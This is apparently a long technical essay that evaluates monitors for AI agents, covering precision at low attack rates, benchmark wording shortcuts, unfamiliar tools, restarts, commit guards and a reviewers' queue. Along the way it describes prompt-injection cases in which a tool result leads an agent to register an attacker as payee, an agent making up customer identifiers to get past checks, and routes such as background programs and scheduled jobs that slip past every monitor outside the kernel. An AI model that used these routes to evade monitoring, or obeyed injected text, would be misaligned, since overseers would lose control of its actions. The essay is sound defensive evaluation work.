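| Type of conversation | Number | Flagged by patterns | Flagged by behavioural check |
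|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: repeated probing | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Attack: bursts of messages | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Attack: gradual escalation | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Attack: switching between senders | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Benign: repeated questions | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Benign: other long conversations | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The patterns caught 23 attacks, the behavioural check caught 40, and together they caught all 50. If their errors had been independent, they would have caught about 45, so they complemented each other better than chance would predict. But they also flagged 25 of the 50 benign conversations, all because of the behavioural check, which can't distinguish an attacker who keeps probing from a customer who keeps asking about her refund. Requiring both parts to flag a conversation would have removed these false alarms, but it would have caught only the 13 escalation attacks.

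Each part flagged either all or none of each type, so the result reflects four kinds of attack more than 50 separate trials. A different mix would change it considerably. For instance, the pair would have had a perfect score if the benign conversations had included no repeated questions.

### Tests with a fitted baseline

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* comes closer to testing the pair this argument concerns. It covers attacks on the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings. Falco, a security tool, applied a written rule that fires when the agent's processes change one of these files. STIDE, a much older anomaly detection method, learned which sequences of six system calls occurred in 176 clean runs and fired at any new sequence. The study doesn't report results for the pair, but its counts are enough to work them out.

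| Method | Attacks flagged (of 55) | Normal runs flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Falco rule | 43 | 21 |
| STIDE baseline | 55 | 58 |
| Either fires | 55 | 58 |
| Both fire | 43 | 21 |

STIDE flagged every run that Falco flagged, so combining them adds nothing. Raising an alarm when either one flags a run gives the same result as STIDE alone, and requiring both gives the same result as Falco alone. This is a poor test of baselines in general, because a single new sequence was enough for STIDE to flag a run, and it flagged nearly every run.

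A more selective baseline in the same study looked at the size and timing of changes to the files. It flagged only 7 of the 60 normal runs and 20 of the 23 attacks it could assess, but the other 32 attacks didn't produce the data it needed. Raising an alarm whenever either this baseline or the Falco rule did would flag between 21 and 28 normal runs and between 43 and 55 attacks. Whether the baseline is worth adding depends on where in those ranges the totals would fall, which the published counts don't show.

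Dang's test of Praetor with Aegis also includes learned behaviour, but it can't separate the effect of Aegis's written attack patterns from the effect of the learned components in both systems.

The next table compares the percentage of all attempted attacks that got past each combination with the percentage expected if the parts' errors were independent.

| Combination | Predicted with independent errors | Observed |
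|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, patterns and behavioural check | 55 of 500 | 81 of 500 |
| Qwen3, patterns and behavioural check | 194 of 500 | 224 of 500 |
| Patterns and behavioural check, longer conversations | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| LlamaFirewall's PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Praetor and Aegis | 0.4% | 0.8% |

In four of the five cases, the monitor missed more attacks than it would have if its parts' errors were independent, so multiplying the parts' miss rates would have made it look safer than it was. In three of those four cases, the monitor still missed fewer attacks than its better part alone.

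The shop could measure the overlap by replaying labelled runs through both parts and counting how many of the baseline's misses the rules catch. It could then lower the baseline's threshold until the baseline alone raised as many false alarms as the pair. If the baseline then caught as many bad runs as the pair, the rules would add little to detection, though the shop might still want them to block unapproved payments.

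## What test scores say about rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

A monitor's precision depends on the attack rate as well as its own error rates. Published tests usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks than an agent is likely to face in real use, and many tests include only tools and kinds of attack that appeared in the detector's training data.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose 2% of the shop's runs are bad, so 10,000 runs include 200 bad ones and 9,800 good ones. The shop's pair raises an alarm when either part fires, with a recall of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 0.0595. It catches 176 of the bad runs and flags 583 of the good ones, so only 176 of its 759 alarms are correct, or about 23%. With an attack rate of $\pi$, the general formula is

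$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-positive rate}}$$

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test. In the paper's example, a medical test is right 99% of the time and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

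Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. If a detector had a recall of 0.7 and flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms would be correct. Perfect recall would raise that to only about 67%. But if the detector flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit these systems more than missed attacks do. The anomaly detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-positive rates far above his target, while the best signature-based detector came close to it on simulated traffic.

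The same calculation for the shop's options, with independent errors, gives:

| Monitor | Bad runs caught (of 200) | Good runs flagged (of 9,800) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 120 | 98 | 55% |
| Baseline alone | 140 | 490 | 22% |
| Either part fires | 176 | 583 | 23% |
| Both parts fire | 84 | 5 | 94% |

The baseline contributes less than the 23% suggests. Adding it to the rules catches 56 more bad runs but raises 485 more false alarms, so only about one in ten of the additional alarms is correct.

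It may be easier to see why the last two rows differ so much if the formula uses odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

At a 2% attack rate, there are 49 harmless cases for every attack, so a monitor's recall must be more than 49 times its false-positive rate before most of its alarms are correct. This ratio is 60 for the rules, 14 for the baseline, and about 15 for the pair when either part can raise an alarm. If both parts must fire and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 840.

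That multiplication is also the weak point of the 94%. If the two parts' false alarms overlap completely, precision falls to 46%.

The attack rate also has to use the same unit, runs or steps, as the recall and the false-positive rate. If 2% of runs are bad, each run has ten steps, and each bad run contains one bad step, then 0.2% of steps are bad. If a monitor scored steps separately, with a recall of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 0.0595 per step, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

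### Test sets full of attacks

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, including evaluations of TraceAegis, Praetor, Agent-Sentry, Trajectory Guard, TrajAD, LlamaFirewall and Zavrak's detector. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, 16% to 86% of the runs were attacks or other anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed evaluations that did better.

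Zavrak's main dataset is at the top of that range. The detector with the highest AUROC on it, a set of decision trees applied to text embeddings, had a recall of 0.927 and a false-positive rate of 0.071. At those rates, about 99% of its alarms are correct if 86% of runs are attacks, but about 21% are correct if 2% of runs are attacks.

The same conversion makes one of Gosmar and Dahl's combinations look worse. Adding text patterns and a behavioural check to their weaker LLM judge, Qwen3, raised its F1, but at a 2% attack rate it would cut precision from 29% to 9%. Both precision figures would probably be higher on ordinary traffic, because so many of the benign messages in the test were hard cases.

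Abbasi and colleagues ran their own experiments on *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a benchmark built from 12,536 synthetic runs. Its agents handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. In the attacked runs, a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction and the agent obeys. In one, a customer asks about loan fees, the fee look-up returns a fake security policy, and the agent registers the attacker as a payee. AgentDrift also has "hard negatives", legitimate runs with suspicious-looking content, such as a request to forward a document to the company's own audit address.

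The test set had 831 attacked runs, 600 ordinary good runs and 225 hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged 80% of the attacked runs in its training data.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten features, such as run length and the length of tool outputs | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
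| Combined model | The ten features and how often each tool appears | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Sequence model | The ten features and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Word model | All the words in tool calls and results | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | at least 0.771 |

Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the combined model would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct one if 2% of runs were attacks. If one run in a thousand were an attack, only 0.4% of alarms would be correct.

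Precision also depends on the kind of good run. The combined model flagged 12% of the ordinary good runs and 39% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the good runs were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The shop could see a similar drop during the kettle recall, when many legitimate runs look strange at once.

When attacks are rare, the less useful of two detectors can have the higher AUROC. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared two generations of Meta's PromptGuard, a classifier for attack phrases, on a private set of English prompts. The older model had an AUROC of 0.987 and the newer one 0.98. When each was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the older model caught 21.2% of attacks and the newer one 97.5%. If 2% of prompts were attacks, precision would be about 30% for the older model and 67% for the newer one.

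A team can measure recall and the false-positive rate on a balanced test set and apply the formula, as Abbasi and colleagues did, so it doesn't need a test set with 2% attacks to get these figures. In an earlier version of their study, they discarded attacked runs until the right share remained, which made the uncertainty range for one estimate about two and a half times as wide.

### Familiar tasks

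Researchers normally train a detector on some runs and test it on others. If they divide the runs at random, the same task can appear in both training and testing. Zavrak measured how much this overlap helps the detector on RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks, by comparing a random split with one that kept the test tasks out of training.

| What the detector reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, separate tasks |
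|---|---|---|
| Tool names, coded arguments and response lengths | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text embeddings of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Zavrak's explanation is that each task tends to use its own tools, so the detector can learn the tasks in its training data instead of what an attack looks like. Even the 0.891 may be too high, because the good runs came from eight language models while the attacked runs all came from one of them, GLM-4-Flash. A detector that reads the text might partly be recognising that model's style.

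On AgentDrift, Abbasi and colleagues found no clear drop on new tasks. The AUROC rose by 0.023 for the combined model and fell by 0.020 for the sequence model, and both changes could be due to chance. The tasks in each AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so new tasks don't introduce new tools. Keeping training and test tasks separate therefore makes for a much harder test on some benchmarks than on others.

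### Unfamiliar tools

To test the effect of new tools directly, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the AgentDrift test runs and left everything else unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
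| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Sequence model with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05–0.07 |

The sequence model was the best detector of the three original models, but it became the worst as more tool calls used unknown tools. When about half the calls did, it fell behind the combined model, and the combined model lost its lead over the behaviour model. The behaviour model doesn't use tool names, so hiding them has no effect on it. A team that chose the sequence model for its high AUROC could therefore regret the choice after replacing half of its tools.

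The sequence model learns a list of numbers for each tool and has one spare list for unknown tools. Every tool in the training data was known, so training never adjusted the spare list. When test runs included unknown tools, the model used the spare list and gave good runs much higher attack scores. The combined model had a similar problem, because a run with no known tools gave it a row of zeros, which had never appeared in its training data.

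Dropout fixes most of this by training the model with missing inputs. Abbasi and colleagues gave each tool name in the sequence model's training data a 20% chance of being replaced with "unknown". This did not hurt performance when all tools were known, and it kept the false-positive rate almost constant as more tools became unknown. The AUROC still fell, but much less than without dropout.

The detectors were also trained on four domains and tested on the fifth, where every tool was new to them. The combined model did worse than the behaviour model in all five domains. Adding training examples without tool counts brought it almost level. In a similar test on recorded runs from AgentDojo, the combined model didn't consistently do worse than the behaviour model, so the size of the problem may depend on the data.

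Good ranking on new tools does not guarantee a good threshold. Abbasi and colleagues built a detector that reads text embeddings of each step, so it handles an unfamiliar tool name like any other text. Its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959 in the new domains. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.001 on the ordinary test set to 0.106 on web tasks, and its recall on banking tasks was only 0.345. After adding a tool, the shop would need to check the detector's false-positive rate and recall on its own runs.

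### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

That embedding detector follows the design of DriftNet, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained and tested on AgentDrift. DriftNet reached an F1 of 0.983 on tasks absent from its training data and flagged only 2.9% of hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues' version reached 0.973 in a similar test, so it seems a reasonable copy.

They then applied all their AgentDrift detectors to recorded AgentDojo runs by five language models. An attack had succeeded in 2,294 of these runs, and the other 392 contained no attack.

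| Detector | AUROC after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on other AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing. At its old threshold, the combined model flagged 22.4% of the good runs and 22.5% of the attacked ones, so an alarm was no evidence of an attack. The last column shows that most of these detectors can learn to recognise attacks in AgentDojo, although the behaviour model is fairly weak there too.

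Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift. Unfamiliar tools can't be the whole explanation, because the word and embedding models ranked runs with new tools well when tested within AgentDrift. The two benchmarks also differ in their attacks, their tasks and their definitions of a successful attack. Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks, so they can't say which difference matters most.

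The result also depends on whether failed attacks count as good runs. Adding 4,987 failed attacks to the good runs raised the transferred detectors' AUROC to between 0.57 and 0.65, which is better than guessing but still too weak to be of much use.

### Wording that gives attacks away

One likely reason for the collapse is that detectors can do well on each benchmark by learning its wording. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote every run in AgentDrift, with separate instructions and one worked example for each type of run, so each type has its own vocabulary. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary good runs in the training data, about 5% of the attacked runs and none of the hard negatives.

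Pinjari and Saint-Germain report similar patterns. About 29% of the planted instructions include an address at the same invented domain, and 75% of the hard negatives mention $5,000. They recommend hiding such details during testing. That may not be enough, because the clues are spread over many words. Removing digits or names changed the AUROC of Abbasi and colleagues' word model by at most 0.001.

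The six features Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to check for shortcuts were too crude to rule them out. A simple model with these features, which included the number of outside recipients and suspicious keywords, reached an AUROC of 0.734 and caught 55% of attacks. They took this as evidence that the remaining attacks can be found only by modelling the sequence of steps, but the word model ignores the order of steps and still reaches 0.999.

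In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the good runs, so a rule that only searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appear in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks, so the rule mostly detects that someone has attempted an attack, whether or not it succeeded.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Indirect Prompt Injections* by testing a defence. They used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs before the agent read them, which cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. They argue that weak attacks make several popular benchmarks too easy. They also found errors in how the benchmarks count success. For example, Agent Security Bench, the source of the attacks in Dang's test of Praetor, counts any call to an attacker's tool as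 a successful attack, even if the tool is harmless.

### AlignmentCheck at a low attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, the LLM judge in LlamaFirewall, without training it on either benchmark. They gave it the user's request and the agent's actions but no tool outputs, so it couldn't rely on the wording of the planted instructions.

Meta's published prompt reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial one. Both scores are far above those of every detector trained on AgentDrift. The next table uses AlignmentCheck's own decisions, which flag a run if any action in it looks wrong.

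| Model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

The judge does much better than the trained detectors on both benchmarks, but most of its alarms would still be false at a 2% attack rate. The 0.320 is the least certain figure, with a 95% range of 0.203 to 0.591, partly because there were so few good runs. Before running the judge, Abbasi and colleagues predicted that the upper end of the 95% range would stay below 0.5 on both benchmarks. That prediction held for Llama but failed for Claude on AgentDojo.

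Claude's false-positive rate was about eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo, so a good result on one benchmark would have given the shop little idea of how many false alarms to expect elsewhere. AgentDrift's hard negatives may account for part of the difference, since legitimate content that looks suspicious can mislead language models. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain used Llama 3.3 to review their finished dataset, it objected to 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because it classified legitimate requests as attacks. However, Llama 3.3 could read the tool outputs, while AlignmentCheck could not in this test.

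The two models also differed on failed attacks in AgentDojo, of which Llama flagged 21.2% and Claude 6.3%. These alarms would be useful to a security team that wants to know about every attempt, but a team that cares only about what its agent did would probably count them as false.

The prompt's good ranking on AgentDojo calls for some caution because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark and may have refined it with those attacks in mind. Abbasi and colleagues also left out PromptGuard 2, used models other than Meta's default and judged the runs after they had finished, so their results apply to the prompt and not to LlamaFirewall as a whole. The results suggest that judging actions against the user's request may address the real problem more directly than learning one benchmark's patterns, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

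### Consequences for a two-part monitor

The trained detectors in the studies by Abbasi and colleagues and by Zavrak learned from labelled attacks. Neither study tested a baseline fitted only to normal runs or combined a learned part with written rules. Such a baseline might do better or worse with new tools, and the studies don't show whether written rules would catch the attacks that these detectors missed.

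The precision formula applies to any pair, and to rules too. Kekatos and colleagues replayed five general rules on AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o. At a 2% attack rate, less than 5% of those rules' alarms would be correct. If a baseline could also raise alarms, that could increase the number of false alarms but not reduce it. Requiring both the rules and the baseline to fire could remove many false alarms, but only if the baseline classified most of the wrongly flagged runs as normal.

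New tools could make a pair that works well today unreliable. Suppose the shop lets its agent issue gift cards, and the baseline's false-positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.657, as the combined model's did when it no longer recognised any tools. If recall stayed the same and errors remained independent, precision would drop from 23% to under 3% for the pair that needs only one part to fire. Precision would still be 57% if both parts had to fire, because the approval rule's false-positive rate wouldn't change. But without a rule for gift cards, this stricter pair would miss every card issued without approval. The shop would have to write that rule and collect new runs for the baseline before it could rely on either pair.

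A benchmark's wording can also distort how much a second part seems to add to a monitor. Almost any baseline would look redundant next to the rule that searches for five phrases on AgentDojo, as would almost any set of rules next to the word model on AgentDrift. Both results would be weak evidence about real traffic, where attackers don't all use the same phrases and no single language model has written all the runs. A fairer test would include tools and attacks that neither part had seen, and would report false alarms separately for ordinary good runs and good runs that look suspicious.

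The shop would also need many more good runs. The 94% precision of the pair that requires both parts to fire depends on a false-positive rate of 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the shop would have to replay about 6,000 good runs without a false alarm. The AgentDojo test had 392. A pair that raised no false alarms on those runs could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 0.8%. With a recall of 0.42, its precision at a 2% attack rate could then be as low as 53%.

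## What an alarm is worth once someone acts on it

Recall and the false-positive rate measure how well a monitor detects bad runs, but not whether anyone is better off after the alarm. That depends on what the alarm triggers, how early it comes and what would have happened without it. The same alarm may be useful or harmful depending on whether the shop restarts the run, warns the agent, blocks the action or asks a person to look.

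### Restarting a run

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work out when it helps to abandon a run and start again. Let $q$ be the chance that the current attempt will succeed if left alone, and $p$ the chance that a fresh attempt will succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor flags a share $\tau$ of the attempts that would fail and a share $\varphi$ of those that would succeed. If every alarm triggers a restart, the success rate changes by

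$$G=(1-q)\,\tau\,p-q\,\varphi\,(1-p)$$

The term before the minus sign is the share of runs that restarts rescue, and the term after it is the share they spoil.

Suppose half of 100 runs would succeed without a restart, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 45 of the 50 runs that would fail and 5 of the 50 that would succeed, so it is right about 90 of the 100 runs. The effect of restarting the flagged runs depends on $p$:

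| Chance that a fresh attempt succeeds | Runs rescued | Runs spoiled | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | −5 points |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 36 | 1 | +35 points |

The monitor makes the same decisions in every row. Even a perfect monitor would rescue no runs in the top row, although it could save money by ending hopeless runs early. These figures are calculations, not measurements of a real monitor.

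The formula assumes that the alarm does not help predict whether a fresh attempt will succeed, which is plausible for repeated attempts at one task but not for a mixture of tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that a failure predictor for coding agents can get a high AUROC just by recognising difficult tasks. Its alarms would then be concentrated on tasks where a second attempt is also likely to fail. The study recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions using the same number of attempts.

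The refund agent has a further problem. Its run can start again cleanly only until it has paid someone or sent an email.

### Restarts on real software bugs

Jain and Vedam also ran coding agents 194 times on 19 bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, all in the mathematics library SymPy. Their alarm was a simple timer rather than a learned monitor. It ended an attempt after 16 model calls and left the other 14 calls in the budget for a fresh one. They estimated its effect by replaying recorded attempts.

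On the first seven bugs, the timer raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%. The whole gain came from one failed attempt at one bug. The same timer cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 68.6% to 26.3% because that model often needed more than 16 calls to find a fix.

Luna's small gain didn't appear again on new bugs. Luna solved seven of them within 15 calls on every attempt, so the timer never went off. On five harder bugs, only one of 25 attempts succeeded. It took 23 calls, and the timer would have stopped it before then. Across all 19 bugs, Luna's success rate was 68.2% with the timer and 68.4% without it.

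Other remedies did no better. When Luna had 60 calls instead of 30 for four hard bugs, none of the 20 attempts found its first fix after call 30. In another test on those bugs, 18 of 20 ordinary attempts ended because the agent kept sending badly formatted commands. Clearing the conversation while keeping the agent's edits eliminated that error, so a monitor that counted formatting errors would have recorded a great improvement. But none of the 20 treated attempts solved its bug, compared with one of the 20 ordinary ones, and the average cost rose by 57%.

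These null results don't show that restarts are useless. Jain and Vedam compared restarting with continuing at 103 combinations of bug, model and moment, and had too little data to tell which was better in any of them. They had only five attempts per bug and model, while their cautious method would need 90 failed attempts and no successes to show that an attempt has less than a 10% chance of succeeding.

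*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites FailFast–RestartSmart, a learned monitor that cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a 5% false-positive rate. A restarted agent in that system can reuse earlier edits, whereas Jain and Vedam studied clean restarts.

### Warnings that spoil good runs

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned monitor on agents while they worked. The monitor, a small language model trained to predict failure, had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the conversation.

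On a set of research questions, even in the best of four set-ups, these interventions cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5%. They had little or no effect on GLM-4.7 in its best set-up. On simulated household tasks, the best set-up raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with two rates. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate without it is above

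$$\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, the recovery rate $r$ was about 12% and the disruption rate $d$ about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent failed more often than that, 89% of the time, and intervention helped. If the refund agent had the same recovery and disruption rates but failed in only 10% of its runs, intervention would cut its success rate from 90% to about 41%.

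Even a correct prediction of failure doesn't determine the best response. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs of household tasks to the same point and tried each available action from there. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%. No threshold on the risk score could separate the two groups.

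One controller was trained on the results of different actions instead of on failure. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to the expert, GPT-5.4, in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%. A controller based on failure risk handed over more often, in 48% of runs, but succeeded in only 37%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks. The training also needs an environment where the same moment can be replayed.

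### Alarms that come too late

Robots differ from agents that call business tools, but researchers can use simulated robots to measure how late an alarm is. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robot arms at regular intervals and restarted them from those points 128,340 times. They called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from there was at least 50%.

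In one main test, only 14 of the 66 failed runs had a point from which the robot could have recovered by simply continuing. In those 14, the median position of the last such point was step 44 of 220. One monitor, which tracks how long the arm has gone without moving noticeably, raised its alarms in failed runs at step 133 on average. When the robot could either continue or use a scripted recovery move, in which it pauses and pulls back, the number of runs with a recoverable point rose to 34. An alarm can therefore come too late for the robot to recover by continuing but early enough for the scripted move to help.

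Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how often alarms were late for a robot that simply continued. Every real monitor was late in more than half of the runs where they could measure this. But random alarms would also have been late in about 73% of one robot model's recoverable failures, so the figures partly reflect how early those runs went wrong.

The thresholds also produced more false alarms than intended. The researchers set each monitor to flag 5% of successful runs in a validation set, but on held-out runs the movement monitor flagged 7.25%, and a classifier that reads the robot model's activations flagged 26.5% on average. The classifier was still good at ranking failures above successes.

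Both rates were far too high for the tested response, which was to stop the robot and start again. The study treats each reset as a loss equal to ten times the duration of a typical successful run. All the failures were timeouts, so stopping one immediately saves the equivalent of at most 0.23 resets, while a needless stop loses the equivalent of about 1.1 to 1.3. With about six successes for every failure, even a monitor that caught every failure at once would break even at a false-positive rate of about 3%. The movement monitor, which was slower and missed some failures, would break even at 1%.

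In the two main tests, no monitor was demonstrably cheaper than never intervening. The activation classifier saved money in some tests of a deliberately weakened robot model, which failed more often. The percentages depend on the assumed costs and don't carry over to refunds, where a bad run can lose $340 instead of a few seconds. The shop can still do the same calculation with its own costs, using the false-positive rate it measures after choosing a threshold.

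### When something has changed but nothing is wrong

Suppose the refund agent reads that a manager has approved a refund on order 1041. Before the agent pays, a colleague adds a note to the order. The record has changed, but the refund is still fine. If the manager had withdrawn the approval instead, the record would also have changed, and the agent should not pay.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested commit guards, which check an action at the moment it takes effect. They used 16 operations on computer systems, such as deleting a file or granting access, and changed the data after the agent had read it. One guard blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, another if the relevant record had changed, and a third only if the written conditions for the action no longer held.

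| What the guard checks | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe actions allowed, foreseen hazards | Unforeseen hazards stopped (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in the system | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| A change to the record | 80% | 0% | 3 |
| The written conditions | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of these guards learns from past runs, but the trade-off resembles the one between a learned baseline and written rules. The 80% depends on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

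The check and the action also have to happen in a single step. When software checked the conditions and then acted in a separate step, forcing a change between the two steps led to unsafe actions in 45.5% of all trials, the same as with no check. With more natural timing the figure was at most 0.2%, but an attacker might be able to choose the timing.

The notice an agent receives after a block affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small language models different notices after blocks where any retry would have been unsafe. When the notice reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried 48.2% of the time. The rate fell to 26.6% with current data, 5.2% when the notice also reported that a condition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the condition. The shop's monitor should therefore report "no manager has approved order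 1041", not just "payment rejected".

### The verifier tax

Stopping an unsafe action doesn't complete the customer's request. Dantas and colleagues highlight a result in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this the "verifier tax" and say the evidence for it comes from one study that nobody has independently replicated.

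In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the "tax" is mainly the extra conversation and computation caused by checking, which multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. The study tested two fairly small open models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. In the strictest set-up, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and then checked it against the company's procedures, so the verifier was an LLM judge rather than a set of coded rules.

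| Model and tasks | Safely completed, no verifier | Safely completed, verifier | All completed, no verifier | All completed, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Blocking didn't make these agents both safe and competent. But their rate of safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, so the results don't show that blocking stopped them from completing tasks safely.

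The verifier intercepted 94% of the forbidden proposals that GPT-OSS-20B made on retail tasks. But the agent made up identifiers in about 94% of that model's retail runs, counting runs with and without verifiers together. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. If such violations still got through in most runs, the interception rate probably doesn't cover all of them.

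The software accepted an agent's last proposal after three rejections in one turn, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs. The weakness of the agents is a more important limitation. Xiao and colleagues' coded contracts, tested with another model and benchmark, blocked nearly all forbidden tasks with almost no loss of permitted ones, so the size of that loss seems to depend on the agent and the checks.

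### Actions that never reach the monitor

A monitor can act only on what passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight set-ups, from no monitor to one in the operating system's kernel (its core). A gateway in front of the shop's payment tool, for example, would miss a script that contacts the payment company directly.

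By their analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every set-up outside the kernel, however many a company combines. These include background programs that keep running after a tool call ends and jobs that the agent schedules for later. A kernel monitor could see at least 13 paths, but it would record that a program opened a file or a connection without recording the tool's name or the customer's request, so it would have trouble applying the approval rule.

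Toyoda and colleagues checked part of this analysis by running 15 actions under each set-up and comparing the monitors' records with an independent record from the kernel. When they combined an agent's built-in permission checks with a gateway, the monitors checked all seven tool calls but not the other eight actions, which still took effect. A real kernel monitor, ActPlane, also missed eight actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored only some kinds of event.

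The tests covered only four of the 15 paths, so the comparison relies on reasoning for the other 11. An action counts as "checked" if it reached a monitor, even if the monitor made the wrong decision. The practical step for the shop is to keep the payment password inside the payment tool, so that a script the agent writes can't pay anyone on its own.

### The reviewers' queue

If the monitor only reports, somebody has to read the reports. Snowflake, a cloud-data company, has published figures for its own detector, which uses language models to look for people misusing agents for cyberattacks. Staff reviewed 610 flagged sessions from the company's internal data:

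| Outcome of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flagged sessions were confirmed detections. If all 28 unresolved cases were genuine, the share would rise to 8%. At ten minutes per session, reviewing all the flagged sessions would take about 100 hours, or nearly five hours for each confirmed case.

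The company is describing its own product and says these figures don't measure production accuracy. The review covered only sessions the detector had flagged, so it can't show how many the detector missed. The low share is unsurprising because precision is much lower when attacks are rare.

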